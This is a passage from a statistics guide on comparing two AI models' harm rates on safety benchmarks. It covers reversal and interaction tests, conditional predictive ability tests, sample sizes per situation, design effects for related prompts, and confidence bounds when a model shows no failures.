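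White and Elbourne recommend choosing the measure before seeing the data, and picking the one investigators expect to vary least between subgroups. A buyer of AI models has a reason to prefer percentage points, because if the safety difference is constant in points, model A's overall lead is the same for any mix of deployment situations. If only the odds ratio is constant, the number of harmful responses that A avoids still depends on the mix.

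#### Gail and Simon's test for reversals

A significant interaction doesn't establish a reversal, even when the estimates point in opposite directions. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) describes a trial with 1,001 patients that tested whether cooling the body during brain surgery improved recovery. Among men, 69% of cooled patients had a good outcome, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The interaction was significant (p = 0.03), but the difference among women was well within sampling error, so the trial didn't establish that cooling was worse for them.

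Gail and Simon published a test for this purpose in 1985. The tester divides each estimated difference by its standard error, squares it, and adds up the squares separately for the differences in each direction:

$$Q^{+}=\sum_{\hat d_s>0}\left(\frac{\hat d_s}{\mathrm{se}_s}\right)^2\qquad Q^{-}=\sum_{\hat d_s<0}\left(\frac{\hat d_s}{\mathrm{se}_s}\right)^2$$

The tester rejects "no reversal" only if both sums are large, so the smaller one decides. Its p-value, as computed in the software function by Held, in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, is

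$$p=\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{j}\frac{1}{2^{\,k-1}}\;P\!\left(\chi^2_j>\min(Q^{+},Q^{-})\right)$$

With two situations, the p-value is half the ordinary chi-squared probability on one degree of freedom. The sums for A and B are about 10.1 in each direction, so p is about 0.0007. In the cooling trial, the smaller sum came from the women, and p was above 0.2.

The test can use differences in percentage points, as in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, or another measure, and the choice can affect the strength of the evidence. Boos and colleagues reprint data from a trial with four subgroups of patients. The test for a reversal gives a p-value of about 0.09 when it uses differences between treatments in the share of patients free of disease after three years, and about 0.03 when it uses relative hazards, which also reflect when each event happened.

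Reversals are hard to detect. Boos and colleagues consider a trial with ten subgroups and enough patients for 80% power to detect the average effect. If two of the subgroups have an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction, Gail and Simon's test has at most 35% power. With one such subgroup, its power is at most 22%. In one of their simulations, tests detected the overall effect in 94% of trials and an interaction in 77%, but the reversal in only 4%, which is below the 5% false alarm rate that Gail and Simon's test permits. Their test detected reversals much more often, in 54% and 76% of trials, when there were large effects in both directions.

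An alternative, the range test, uses only the largest standardised difference in each direction. It should do better when few subgroups go against the rest, and it is identical to Gail and Simon's test when there are only two subgroups. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes both tests as biased and not very powerful. Bayman and colleagues instead calculate the probability of a reversal directly, starting by assuming that subgroups tend to respond alike. For the cooling trial, this probability rose from 16% before the data to 64% after. The probability of a reversal large enough to matter to doctors, about 10 points in each direction, was effectively zero.

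In the scaffold results, DeepSeek led Llama by 3.2 points when Gringras called the models directly but trailed by 12.8 under map-reduce. If the responses were independent, those gaps were about 2.5 and 10 standard errors, and Gail and Simon's test gives a p-value of about 0.006. The result holds even though both configurations used the same questions, because with two situations the test amounts to requiring a significant one-sided result in each. The p-value overstates the evidence, however, because this pair stood out among 30 comparisons.

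### Situations described by several features

Separate tests become awkward when a situation combines language, tools and number of turns, or when providers keep updating their models so that relative safety changes over time. Economists have a similar problem when they compare forecasts, because one method may predict inflation better in booms and another in recessions. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, developed a test for such cases, and others have built on it. The papers on these tests discussed below all deal with economic and financial forecasts. Using the tests on harm rates is therefore an adaptation, and there may be no published study that applies them to AI safety.

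The test compares losses, which for safety can be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. It works as follows:

1. For each shared case $i$, subtract B's loss from A's. The loss difference $\Delta L_i$ is 1 if only A causes harm, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let $\mathcal F_i$ be the information available before the models respond. The null hypothesis is $E[\Delta L_i\mid\mathcal F_i]=0$, which means that nothing known beforehand predicts which model will do worse.
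3. Choose $q$ features that are known beforehand and put them in a list $h_i$. If the null hypothesis is true, then $E[h_i\,\Delta L_i]=0$. Given $\mathcal F_i$, each feature is just a fixed number, and a fixed number times an expected difference of zero is zero.
4. Multiply each loss difference by the features to get $Z_i=h_i\,\Delta L_i$, and average over all $n$ cases to get $\bar Z$. If the null hypothesis is true, every entry of $\bar Z$ should be close to zero.
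5. Measure the distance of $\bar Z$ from zero with a Wald statistic, which scales several estimates by their sampling error and allows for correlation between them:

$$T=n\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z,\qquad \hat\Omega=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Z_iZ_i'$$

Under the null hypothesis and in large samples, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom.

For A and B, let one feature be 1 in chats and 0 in tool work, and let the other be the reverse. Over the 2,000 cases, the loss differences add up to −20 in chats and +20 in tool work, so $\bar Z=(-0.01,\;0.01)$. In each situation 40 cases have a loss difference of 1 or −1, so the diagonal entries of $\hat\Omega$ are $40/2000=0.02$. The other entries are zero because no case is both a chat and a tool task. Then

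$$T=2000\left(\frac{0.01^2}{0.02}+\frac{0.01^2}{0.02}\right)=20$$

This exactly equals the sum of the two McNemar statistics because $\hat\Omega$ doesn't subtract the mean of $Z_i$, which is zero under the null hypothesis.

The Diebold-Mariano test, which dates from 1995, is the standard test of equal average accuracy. It divides the average loss difference by its standard error, with an allowance for correlation between successive forecasts. Giacomini and White's test reduces to a test of this kind if the only feature is the constant 1. A and B have an average loss difference of $(-20+20)/2000=0$, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic is zero however many cases the tester adds in equal numbers. The tests of the four null hypotheses give these results:

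| Null hypothesis | Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages | Diebold-Mariano | 0 | 1 |
| Equality in every situation | Giacomini-White, one feature per situation | 20.0 (2 degrees of freedom) | 0.00005 |
| Constant difference | Interaction test on percentage points | 20.2 (1 degree of freedom) | 0.000007 |
| No reversal | Gail-Simon | 10.1 (smaller sum) | 0.0007 |

The outcome of the Giacomini-White test depends on which features the tester chooses, and Giacomini and White call this dependence both a shortcoming and an advantage. Suppose a tester records only whether each case is in English or Swahili, and half the cases in each language are tool tasks. A and B then tie in both languages, and the test can't detect the reversal between chats and tools. Adding irrelevant features, on the other hand, reduces the test's power. With 500 cases per situation, the joint test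 on the two right features has about 80% power, but adding eight features unrelated to the models' safety would reduce it to just over 50%.

If the tester rejects the null hypothesis, the same features can help predict which model will be safer next time. Giacomini and White suggest regressing the loss difference on these features. For A and B, the predicted difference is $-0.02+0.04\,t$, where $t$ is 1 for tool tasks and 0 for chats. This gives $-0.02$ for chats, which favours A, and $0.02$ for tool tasks, which favours B.

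Chen and Lai (2026), in *Self-Normalized Tests for Multistep Conditional Predictive Ability*, ran simulations in which the average difference is zero by design. In one of them, a state $S$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the loss difference is $d(S-p)$ plus noise. Each method is better in one of the two states, and the two effects average to zero for any $p$ and $d$. A and B fit this pattern, with $p = 1/2$ and $d = 4$ points.

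Chen and Lai created 5,000 artificial data sets at each of eight sample sizes, from 50 to 400 forecasts. As the sample grew, the tests that used information about the state or a similar predictor rejected their null hypothesis more often, approaching 100% of the time. Chen and Lai report that the tests of averages still rejected theirs only about 5% of the time, the rate expected from chance alone, because that hypothesis was true.

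The simulations also included cases where the methods were equally accurate in every state, so any rejection was a false alarm. The traditional version of the Giacomini-White test rejected in 8% to 16% of these data sets instead of the intended 5%, and the Diebold-Mariano test in 8% to 13%. The forecasts were for several steps ahead, so their errors overlapped in time and were correlated, and the usual corrections for correlation work poorly in small samples. Chen and Lai's main test avoids estimating the correlation by dividing by a measure of how much the running total of $Z_i$ fluctuates, which cancels the unknown variance. Its false alarm rate stayed between 4% and 6%.

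### Zhu and Timmermann's objection

Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that the null hypothesis of the Giacomini-White test is almost never true in the setting it was designed for. Economists usually measure loss by the squared error. For an outcome $y$ and two forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$,

$$(y-f_1)^2-(y-f_2)^2=(f_2-f_1)(2y-f_1-f_2)$$

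The forecaster already knows $f_1$ and $f_2$, so if they differ, the expected value of the right-hand side is zero only if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. This must hold at every date.

Forecasters normally re-estimate their methods from a window of recent data, so each forecast contains estimation error. For the null hypothesis to hold, expected inflation would have to follow the midpoint of the two forecasts, including these errors, which the economy has no reason to respond to. Zhu and Timmermann also prove that the null hypothesis can't hold if the expected outcome depends on data older than the window. Giacomini and White knew about the midpoint condition, and they simulated data for which their null hypothesis was true by generating the forecasts first and then placing the outcomes around the midpoint.

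The objection also matters in practice, because the formula for $\hat\Omega$ is correct only if successive values of $Z_i$ are uncorrelated, as the null hypothesis implies. Using the formula to test equal averages when that hypothesis is false can produce far too many false alarms. In Zhu and Timmermann's worst simulated case with 100 forecasts, a test that should have rejected 5% of the time did so 53% of the time. Splitting the data into blocks and running a t-test on the block averages reduced this to 12%.

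In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, McCracken (2020) answers part of the objection by constructing an example in which the null hypothesis is true even though one method has an estimated parameter. He agrees that the hypothesis is extremely narrow. If Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan both forecast inflation, the expected rate would have to be the average of their two forecasts every month. For the hypothesis to hold for Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs as well, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs would always have to make the same forecast. Since the hypothesis is nearly always false, a good test should nearly always reject it, but in McCracken's simulations power was generally well below 25% except in the largest samples.

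Much of this doesn't apply to a comparison of two fixed language models. Their weights don't change between test cases, so there is no estimation window. If the tester draws prompts independently, the loss differences are uncorrelated and $\hat\Omega$ is right. The differences are correlated when several prompts share a template or are translations of one another. The tester should then sum $Z_i$ within each group of related prompts before estimating the variance. The differences are also correlated in usage logs, where similar requests arrive together and providers may update a model partway through. Methods like Chen and Lai's would be more suitable for such logs.

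McCracken's earlier note, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence*, recommends against using these tests with a "fixed scheme", in which economists estimate a forecasting method's parameters once, from the early part of the same series that they go on to forecast. A safety test of fixed models probably doesn't have this problem if its prompts are independent of the models' training data.

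The doubt about whether the null hypothesis can be true partly carries over. Harm is a yes-or-no outcome, so there is no midpoint condition. But if $\mathcal F_i$ includes the full text of the prompt, the null hypothesis requires both models to have the same probability of causing harm on every prompt, which is hardly ever true of two different models. A tester can avoid this by conditioning only on the situation. The null hypothesis is then that the harm rates are equal within each situation, which can be true even if each model is worse on some prompts. Giacomini and White allow for this smaller information set, while Zhu and Timmermann analyse the full set.

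Even when two models have practically equal rates within each situation, those rates are unlikely to match exactly. Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the models differ in ways the chosen features predict. Showing that the models are equally safe requires an equivalence test, not just a failure to reject.

### Which models remain candidates in each situation

A rejection in the joint test doesn't show where the models differ or which one to use. Two newer methods address this. One is for a feature that varies continuously, such as conversation length, and the other is for separate states, such as chats and tool work.

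Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg (2022), in *Conditional superior predictive ability*, take one method as the benchmark. Their null hypothesis is that the benchmark's expected loss is no higher than any competitor's at every value of the feature. With A as the benchmark and $x$ as the number of turns, it is

$$h_A(x)\le h_B(x)\quad\text{for every }x$$

The tester estimates the curve of differences between the models without assuming a particular shape, and allows for sampling error along the whole curve at once. If A is clearly worse at any length, the tester rejects the hypothesis that A is the safest model at every length. The tester then repeats the test with each model as the benchmark, and the models that aren't rejected form what Li and colleagues call a confidence set.

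If A is safer in short conversations and B in long ones, the tester will reject both given enough data, and the set will be empty. An empty set is evidence of a reversal because, without a reversal, one model would be at least as safe as the other at every length, and the tester would wrongly reject both no more often than the 5% allowed for one test. Li and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of inflation and market volatility, but *Conditional evaluation of predictive models* (2024), which introduces software for the method, says it also works for independent observations that aren't ordered in time. Independently drawn prompts are observations of this kind.

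Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, point out that this approach rules out features that take only a few values, such as whether the market is in crisis. It also looks for a method that is best everywhere, which may not exist. They instead make a separate list of candidates for each state. The analyst starts with all the methods and tests whether they have equal expected loss in that state. If the test rejects equality, the analyst drops the worst method and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. In large samples, the final list contains the best method for that state with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

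Bauer and Kazak give the example of a risk manager who has two models of market volatility, one more accurate in calm markets and the other in a crisis. A Diebold-Mariano test on all the data can only identify the model that is better on average, which will be the wrong one in one of the two market states. The Giacomini-White test can show that the models differ in at least one state, but its follow-up rule picks the model with the lower average loss in each state, however small the gap.

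This matters when the evidence is strong in one situation and weak in another. Suppose A and B again answer 1,000 shared cases of each kind, with these results:

| | Harmful responses from A | Harmful responses from B | McNemar statistic | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 12 | 14 | 0.2 | A and B |
| Work with tools | 30 | 10 | 10.0 | B |
| All cases | 42 | 24 | 4.9 | B |

The joint test gives 10.2 on two degrees of freedom, with p of about 0.006, so the tester rejects the hypothesis that the models are equal in every situation. Giacomini and White's rule would then assign chats to A because of a gap of two responses in 1,000. Bauer and Kazak's method keeps both models as candidates for chats and only B for tool work. A buyer could therefore use B for everything, or choose the chat model on price. Bauer and Kazak's method limits the risk of wrongly dropping the best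 model separately for each situation, so the chance of at least one such mistake grows with the number of situations.

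## How many test cases a comparison by situation needs

With 1,000 cases per situation, the running example gave clear evidence that A is safer in chats and B in tool work. A tester has to choose the number of cases before seeing any results, and a test with too few may miss a real difference. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) lists four things that determine the number: the rate of false alarms the tester will accept, the power, the smallest difference that would matter, and how much the outcome varies. The calculations below use the conventional two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power.

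### Telling two harm rates apart

Suppose each model answers $n$ independent cases in one situation, with true harm rates $h_A$ and $h_B$ and a true safety difference $d=h_A-h_B$. The measured difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{V/n}$, where

$$V=h_A(1-h_A)+h_B(1-h_B)$$

A result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them fall short of it by less than 0.84 standard errors or exceed it. The test therefore has 80% power when the true difference is $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors from zero. Setting $|d|=2.80\sqrt{V/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

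$$n=\frac{7.85\,V}{d^2}$$

For rates of 1% and 3%, $V$ is $0.0099+0.0291=0.039$ and $d^2$ is 0.0004, so each model must answer about 765 cases in each situation to tell the two rates apart. Hickey and colleagues' slightly different version of the formula gives 768. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 cases per model. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the same number, and none of the eight benchmarks it audits is that large.

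When harm is rare, the number of harmful responses matters more than the number of cases. $V$ is close to $h_A+h_B$, so if one rate is $r$ times the other, the comparison needs about $7.85\left(\frac{r+1}{r-1}\right)^2$ harmful responses from the two models combined. That is about 31 for a threefold difference and 71 for a twofold one, however rare the harm is.

A test with 80% power still misses one real difference in five. Raising power to 90% takes about 1,025 cases instead of 765. Even with 765 cases, the 95% interval around a measured difference of 2 points runs from about 0.6 to 3.4. The tester should put the smallest difference that would affect the decision into the formula, not the difference they hope to find. If the first is half the second, the test needs roughly four times as many cases.

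### What pairing saves

When both models answer the same cases, let $q$ be the share on which exactly one of them causes harm. The difference between the models on a single case then has a variance of $q-d^2$, so the number of shared cases is

$$n=\frac{7.85\,(q-d^2)}{d^2}$$

The saving depends on how many failures the models share. For a model A that causes harm in 1% of cases and a model B that does so in 3%, the results are:

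| Share of A's failures that are also B's | Cases where exactly one model fails | Shared cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 385 |
| Half | 3% | 581 |
| 3%, as expected by chance | 3.94% | 765 |
| None | 4% | 777 |

Pairing can therefore halve the number of cases each model has to answer, or not reduce it at all. Even in the last row, the tester writes 777 cases instead of two sets of 765, although both models still have to answer all 777.

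The 385 figure is approximate because the models would disagree on only about eight cases. With 385 cases, McNemar's exact test would have about 78% power. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the exact test has clearly less power than the ordinary one, while a variant called the mid-p test has nearly as much.

Wang finds that, on many tests of ability, the variance of a paired difference between real models is about the same as the variance of one model's score. Without pairing, the variance of the difference would be about twice as large, so pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed.

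Harmful responses may overlap less. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven models and found 1,535 harmful responses. They came from 509 prompts, and only 18 of those made all seven models fail. But the 509 prompts caused an average of three failures each, so when one model failed on a prompt, a second model also failed at least a third of the time on average. For two models with the average harm rate in that data, 3.7%, this much overlap would cut the number of test cases needed by about 30%. The reduction is probably larger for related models, since on 43 prompts all three Gemma models failed and no model from another family did.

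A tester can estimate the overlap from a pilot or earlier results. *evalci* can then simulate the power of a comparison for a chosen share of cases whose outcomes are linked across the two models.

### Gelman's factor of 16

These numbers are for a difference within one situation. Showing that the difference changes between situations can take far more cases. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman gives a rule of thumb for two equally large groups. It compares an interaction with a main effect, which here is the safety difference averaged over both situations. The argument has four steps:

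1. An interaction is harder to estimate precisely: its standard error is twice that of the main effect.
2. It is reasonable to suppose that the interaction is half as large as the main effect.
3. The interaction is then four times smaller relative to its standard error.
4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so equal power takes $4^2=16$ times as many cases.

If the difference between two models has variance $V/n$ in each of two situations, the average of the two differences has variance $V/2n$, and the gap between them has variance $2V/n$. The gap's variance is four times as large as the average's, so its standard error is twice as large.

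The second step is an assumption, and Gelman says so. He has in mind treatments in medicine or psychology whose effects vary somewhat but point the same way for everyone. With other patterns, the factor changes. The table applies his examples to two models, keeping $V$ at 0.039 in each situation:

| A's lead in chats | A's lead in tool work | Average lead | Change in lead | Cases to detect the average lead | Cases to detect the change |
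|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 2 points | 1 point | 383 | 6,120 |
| 3 points | 1 point | 2 points | 2 points | 383 | 1,530 |
| 4 points | 0 | 2 points | 4 points | 383 | 383 |
| 2 points | −2 points | 0 | 4 points | No number is enough | 383 |

These numbers of cases are for each model in each situation. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) found the same pattern in simulated medical trials. Detecting a difference in treatment effect between subgroups needed four times the sample required to detect the overall effect when the two were the same size, and at least 100 times when the difference was less than a fifth of the overall effect.

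Most tests have, at best, enough cases to compare models on their averages. If a test has 80% power for the main effect and the interaction is half as large, it has only about 10% power for the interaction. Gelman points out that significant interactions in such a test will look more than three times larger than they are, because only an overestimate can reach significance. A large interaction in a small benchmark will therefore probably shrink when someone repeats the test.

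Testing each situation separately does not avoid this problem. Suppose A's lead is the same in chats and tool work, and the tester has just enough cases to detect the average lead with 80% power. Each situation alone then has about 51% power, so about half of such comparisons will show a significant lead in one situation but not the other. In Brookes and colleagues' simulations with no real subgroup effect, separate tests wrongly indicated a subgroup effect in 7% to 66% of trials. Interaction tests did so in 5%, which is the intended error rate.

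### Why a full reversal is easier to detect

In the running example, the safety difference changes by 4 points between chats and tool work. The number of cases per model and situation needed to detect a change is

$$n=\frac{7.85\,(V_1+V_2)}{(d_1-d_2)^2}$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values of $V$ in the two situations. Here it gives $7.85\times0.078/0.0016$, or about 383. That is half of the 765 needed to establish either difference alone, because the change is twice as large as each difference while its variance is only doubled.

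Establishing the reversal takes more cases than detecting the interaction. With 383 cases, Gail and Simon's test for a reversal has only about 40% power, because it requires sufficient evidence in both situations. Raising the power to 80% takes about 817 cases per model and situation. A tester who wants each difference to be significant on its own at the two-sided 5% level needs about 1,005.

A reversal needs even more cases when one of its two differences is much smaller than the other, because the smaller one determines how many are needed. Gringras's results include such a reversal between DeepSeek and Llama. If the measured rates were the true ones, detecting the interaction would take 275 independent cases per model and configuration, but establishing DeepSeek's 3.2-point lead in direct use would take about 3,300, more than the study's roughly 2,600.

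#### Equal numbers in each situation

Giving each situation the same share of the test as it has of real use wastes cases if the aim is to compare situations. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, show that the total number of cases needed to detect an interaction is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of cases in one of two groups, so a 90/10 split needs 2.8 times as many cases as an even one. In the running example, this raises the total per model from about 765 to 2,130.

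Medical researchers can't always control who enrols in a trial, and Reichmann and colleagues found that trials lose statistical power when the groups are less balanced than planned. Setting a quota for each group prevented that loss in their simulations. A tester who writes the prompts can easily set a quota for each situation, and can still calculate an average for any deployment mix by weighting the results.

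### More situations and related prompts

Comparing the models in ten situations gives ten chances of a false alarm. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes a trial with 15 subgroup tests, which had a better than even chance of at least one significant result by luck alone. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten situations each result must reach $p<0.005$. This raises the multiplier in the formula from 7.85 to 13.3. The number of cases needed to distinguish 1% from 3% rises from 765 to about 1,300 per model in each situation, or about 13,000 per model across all ten. Power is still 80% in each situation, so the tester should expect to miss two in every ten real differences of that size.

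All of these numbers assume independent cases. If prompts come in groups of $m$, such as translations or variants of one template, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group, the tester must multiply the number of cases by the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten variants of each template and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the tester needs about 2,140 cases from 214 templates instead of 765 independent cases. If the tester wrote only 77 templates with ten variants each, the resulting 770 prompts would provide as much information as about 275 independent ones.

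Real design effects can be much larger. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested AI models on 36 code-editing tasks, with 13 runs of each. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome, so the 468 runs provided as much information as 38 to 195 independent runs. The original sample-size calculation covered the number of runs but not the number of tasks. For one model, a change in wording had a measured effect of 27.6 points, but the study could neither show nor rule out an effect of that size.

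Translating the same prompts into several languages can be an inefficient way to estimate an average over those languages. On a set of school mathematics problems in many languages, Miller found that the correct standard error of a model's average score was 1.88 times the naive one, which corresponds to a design effect of about 3.5 (1.88 squared). Translations can still be efficient for testing whether the safety difference between models changes from one language to another, because each prompt is compared with its own translation and whatever makes it unusual in both languages cancels out.

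### More prompts or more answers per prompt

A tester can also collect more data by asking each prompt several times, which reduces only the error from the model's varying answers. If $\rho$ is now the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts, and each model answers every prompt $K$ times, the number of prompts for 1% against 3% is

$$n=765\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

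With $\rho=0.5$, the numbers are:

| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 765 | 765 |
| 2 | 574 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 459 | 2,296 |
| 10 | 421 | 4,209 |

The comparison needs at least 383 prompts, however many times each is repeated. How much repeats help depends on how the risk of harm is spread across prompts. If every prompt carried the same small risk, $\rho$ would be zero, and ten answers to each of 77 prompts would do as well as one answer to each of 765. If a few prompts always drew a harmful response and the rest never did, $\rho$ would be 1 and repeats would be useless. In Miller's example of 198 questions with evenly spread difficulty, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

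*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much safety results vary when the same prompt is repeated. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times per prompt, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the random choice of words, and temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely word each time. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers.

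That sounds like a serious problem for tests with one answer per prompt, but most of those prompts got the same label nearly every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label of a single answer with the most common label among the five answers at the same temperature:

| Temperature | Match with one answer | Match with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
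| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, and more at high temperatures. This is good advice for someone who needs to know how a model usually responds to a particular prompt. But one answer per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of the harm rate across a whole situation, because some prompts will look worse than usual and others better. A tester who collects several answers per prompt should average them. Using the most common label instead can bias the estimate, since a prompt that draws harm in two answers out of five would count as safe.

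For a fixed number of responses, new prompts also give a more precise estimate than repeated ones. With $\rho=0.5$, answering 876 prompts three times each would give a standard error 41% larger than answering 2,628 different prompts once each. Repeats make sense when new cases are hard to produce, for example because a tester has to build a simulated office for each one or find a Swahili speaker to write it.

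Repeats are also more useful for some kinds of harm than others. In Larsen's results for Llama, 89% of prompts about copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the results suggest concentrating repeats on requests where the line between safe and harmful is unclear.

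Some of the variation comes from the judge, which sometimes gave identical responses different labels. At temperature zero, 81 prompts received more than one label for Qwen 2.5, and for at least nine of them all five responses were identical. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the number of repeats needed, because the test would then measure a model that behaves differently from the one in use. Lowering it can also replace variation among answers to the same prompt with variation between prompts, which repeats can't reduce. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance that remains no matter how many answers the tester collects per prompt.

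### What existing tests can detect

Gringras planned for 500 cases in each combination of model, configuration and benchmark, which gave 80% power to detect a drop of about 5.8 points from a safe-response rate of 90%. (The formula used here gives 5.9.) On the sycophancy questions, where about a third of responses were safe, the detectable difference rises to about 8 points, because $V$ is largest when safe and unsafe responses are equally common. Opus led GPT-5.2 by only 6.5 points on those questions in direct use, so it is unsurprising that the result was barely significant. The changes of 17 and 19 points under map-reduce were much larger than the detectable difference. Gringras notes that the calculation is pessimistic because it leaves out the gain from using the same questions in every configuration.

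Five hundred cases is a lot by the standards of published comparisons. The 20-model comparison by Contreras had about 22 prompts per domain. If one model gives unsafe responses 14% of the time, another would have to do so about 50% of the time for 22 prompts to reliably show a difference. Even 500 cases are too few for uncommon harms. With 500, we can distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of about 3.7%, but not from one of 2%.

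Testers can report the smallest difference a benchmark can detect, so that readers know how large a difference a tie could hide. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of tests for medical uses of language models, does this for paired comparisons among nine models. The smallest detectable difference ranges from 0.8 points on a test of written instructions for patients to 8.7 points on another benchmark, and is 4.0 points on the test of detecting privacy problems. A two-point gap between models would therefore be large enough to detect reliably on the patient-instructions test, but too small on the other two.

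Such reporting is rare. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers on benchmarks report any statistics. Arawjo also warns that standard methods can be unreliable with fewer than 100 cases, and his software does not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15. The formulas above share this weakness because they assume the measured difference is roughly normally distributed. A simulation is safer when there are few cases or very few failures.

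### A table for planning

The table gives the number of cases per model needed in each situation for 80% power, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of situations. The numbers are based on independent cases, one answer to each, and no gain from pairing. If the prompts come in related groups, the number needed is the one in the table multiplied by the design effect.

| Harm rates | Difference | One situation | Five situations | Ten situations | Total per model for ten |
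|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.1 points | 23,500 | 35,000 | 39,900 | 399,000 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 0.5 points | 4,670 | 6,950 | 7,920 | 79,200 |
| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 2,320 | 3,450 | 3,930 | 39,300 |
| 1% and 3% | 2 points | 765 | 1,140 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 432 | 642 | 732 | 7,320 |
| 10% and 15% | 5 points | 683 | 1,020 | 1,160 | 11,600 |
| 30% and 40% | 10 points | 353 | 526 | 599 | 5,990 |

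## Comparing models on rare harms

Many serious harms occur in far fewer than one in a thousand uses, so a test of ordinary size may find no failures in either of the models it compares. Suppose model A causes harm in 1 of 1,000 uses and model B in 1 of 100,000. If each answers 1,000 test cases, A has a 37% chance of no failures and B a 99% chance, so about 36% of such tests would show the two models tied at zero. Over a million uses, however, A would cause harm about 1,000 times and B about 10 times.

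The usual standard error formula does not work when a test finds no failures, so the confidence interval has to be calculated another way. The measured rate is zero, which makes the standard error zero and gives an interval from 0 to 0.

### The rule of three

If a model's true harm rate is $h$, it passes all of $n$ independent cases with probability $(1-h)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

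$$(1-h)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-h)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

For small rates, $\ln(1-h)$ is close to $-h$, so $h\approx 3/n$. Bandana Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gives the exact bound as $1-0.05^{1/n}$. If a model has no failures in 520 cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. Showing that a model causes harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 cases without a failure.

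If neither of two models causes harm in $n$ test cases each, the results limit the difference between their harm rates. For 95% confidence in that difference, each model's rate needs a 97.5% upper bound, which is about $3.7/n$. With 1,000 cases each, the difference could be anywhere from −0.37 to +0.37 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates has no limit, because either rate could be almost zero.

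Two clean results also provide no evidence about which model is safer. They are equally likely whether A's harm rate is 2 in 100,000 and B's is 1 in 100,000 or the other way round, however many cases the tester adds. The tester needs several failures to tell the models apart. If both models answer the same cases and A never fails, five failures by B are not quite significant in McNemar's exact test (p = 0.06), but six are (p = 0.03). At a rate of 1 in 100,000, B would need about 600,000 cases to produce six failures.

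Distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 from 2 in 100,000 takes even more cases. The sample-size formula for two harm rates gives $7.85\times0.00003/0.00001^2$, or about 2.4 million cases per model. A tester comparing models in ten situations, with a correction for ten tests, would need about 40 million cases per model in total.

### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur measures the evidence in a clean result with a likelihood ratio. Suppose a model is either risky, with harm rate $p$, or acceptable, with a lower rate $rp$. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result if the model is risky, divided by the probability if it is acceptable:

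$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

The tester multiplies the earlier odds that the model is risky by $\Lambda$. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on AdvBench gives a ratio of 0.07, which would lower a tester's estimate of the chance that the model is risky from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the estimate falls only to 44%.

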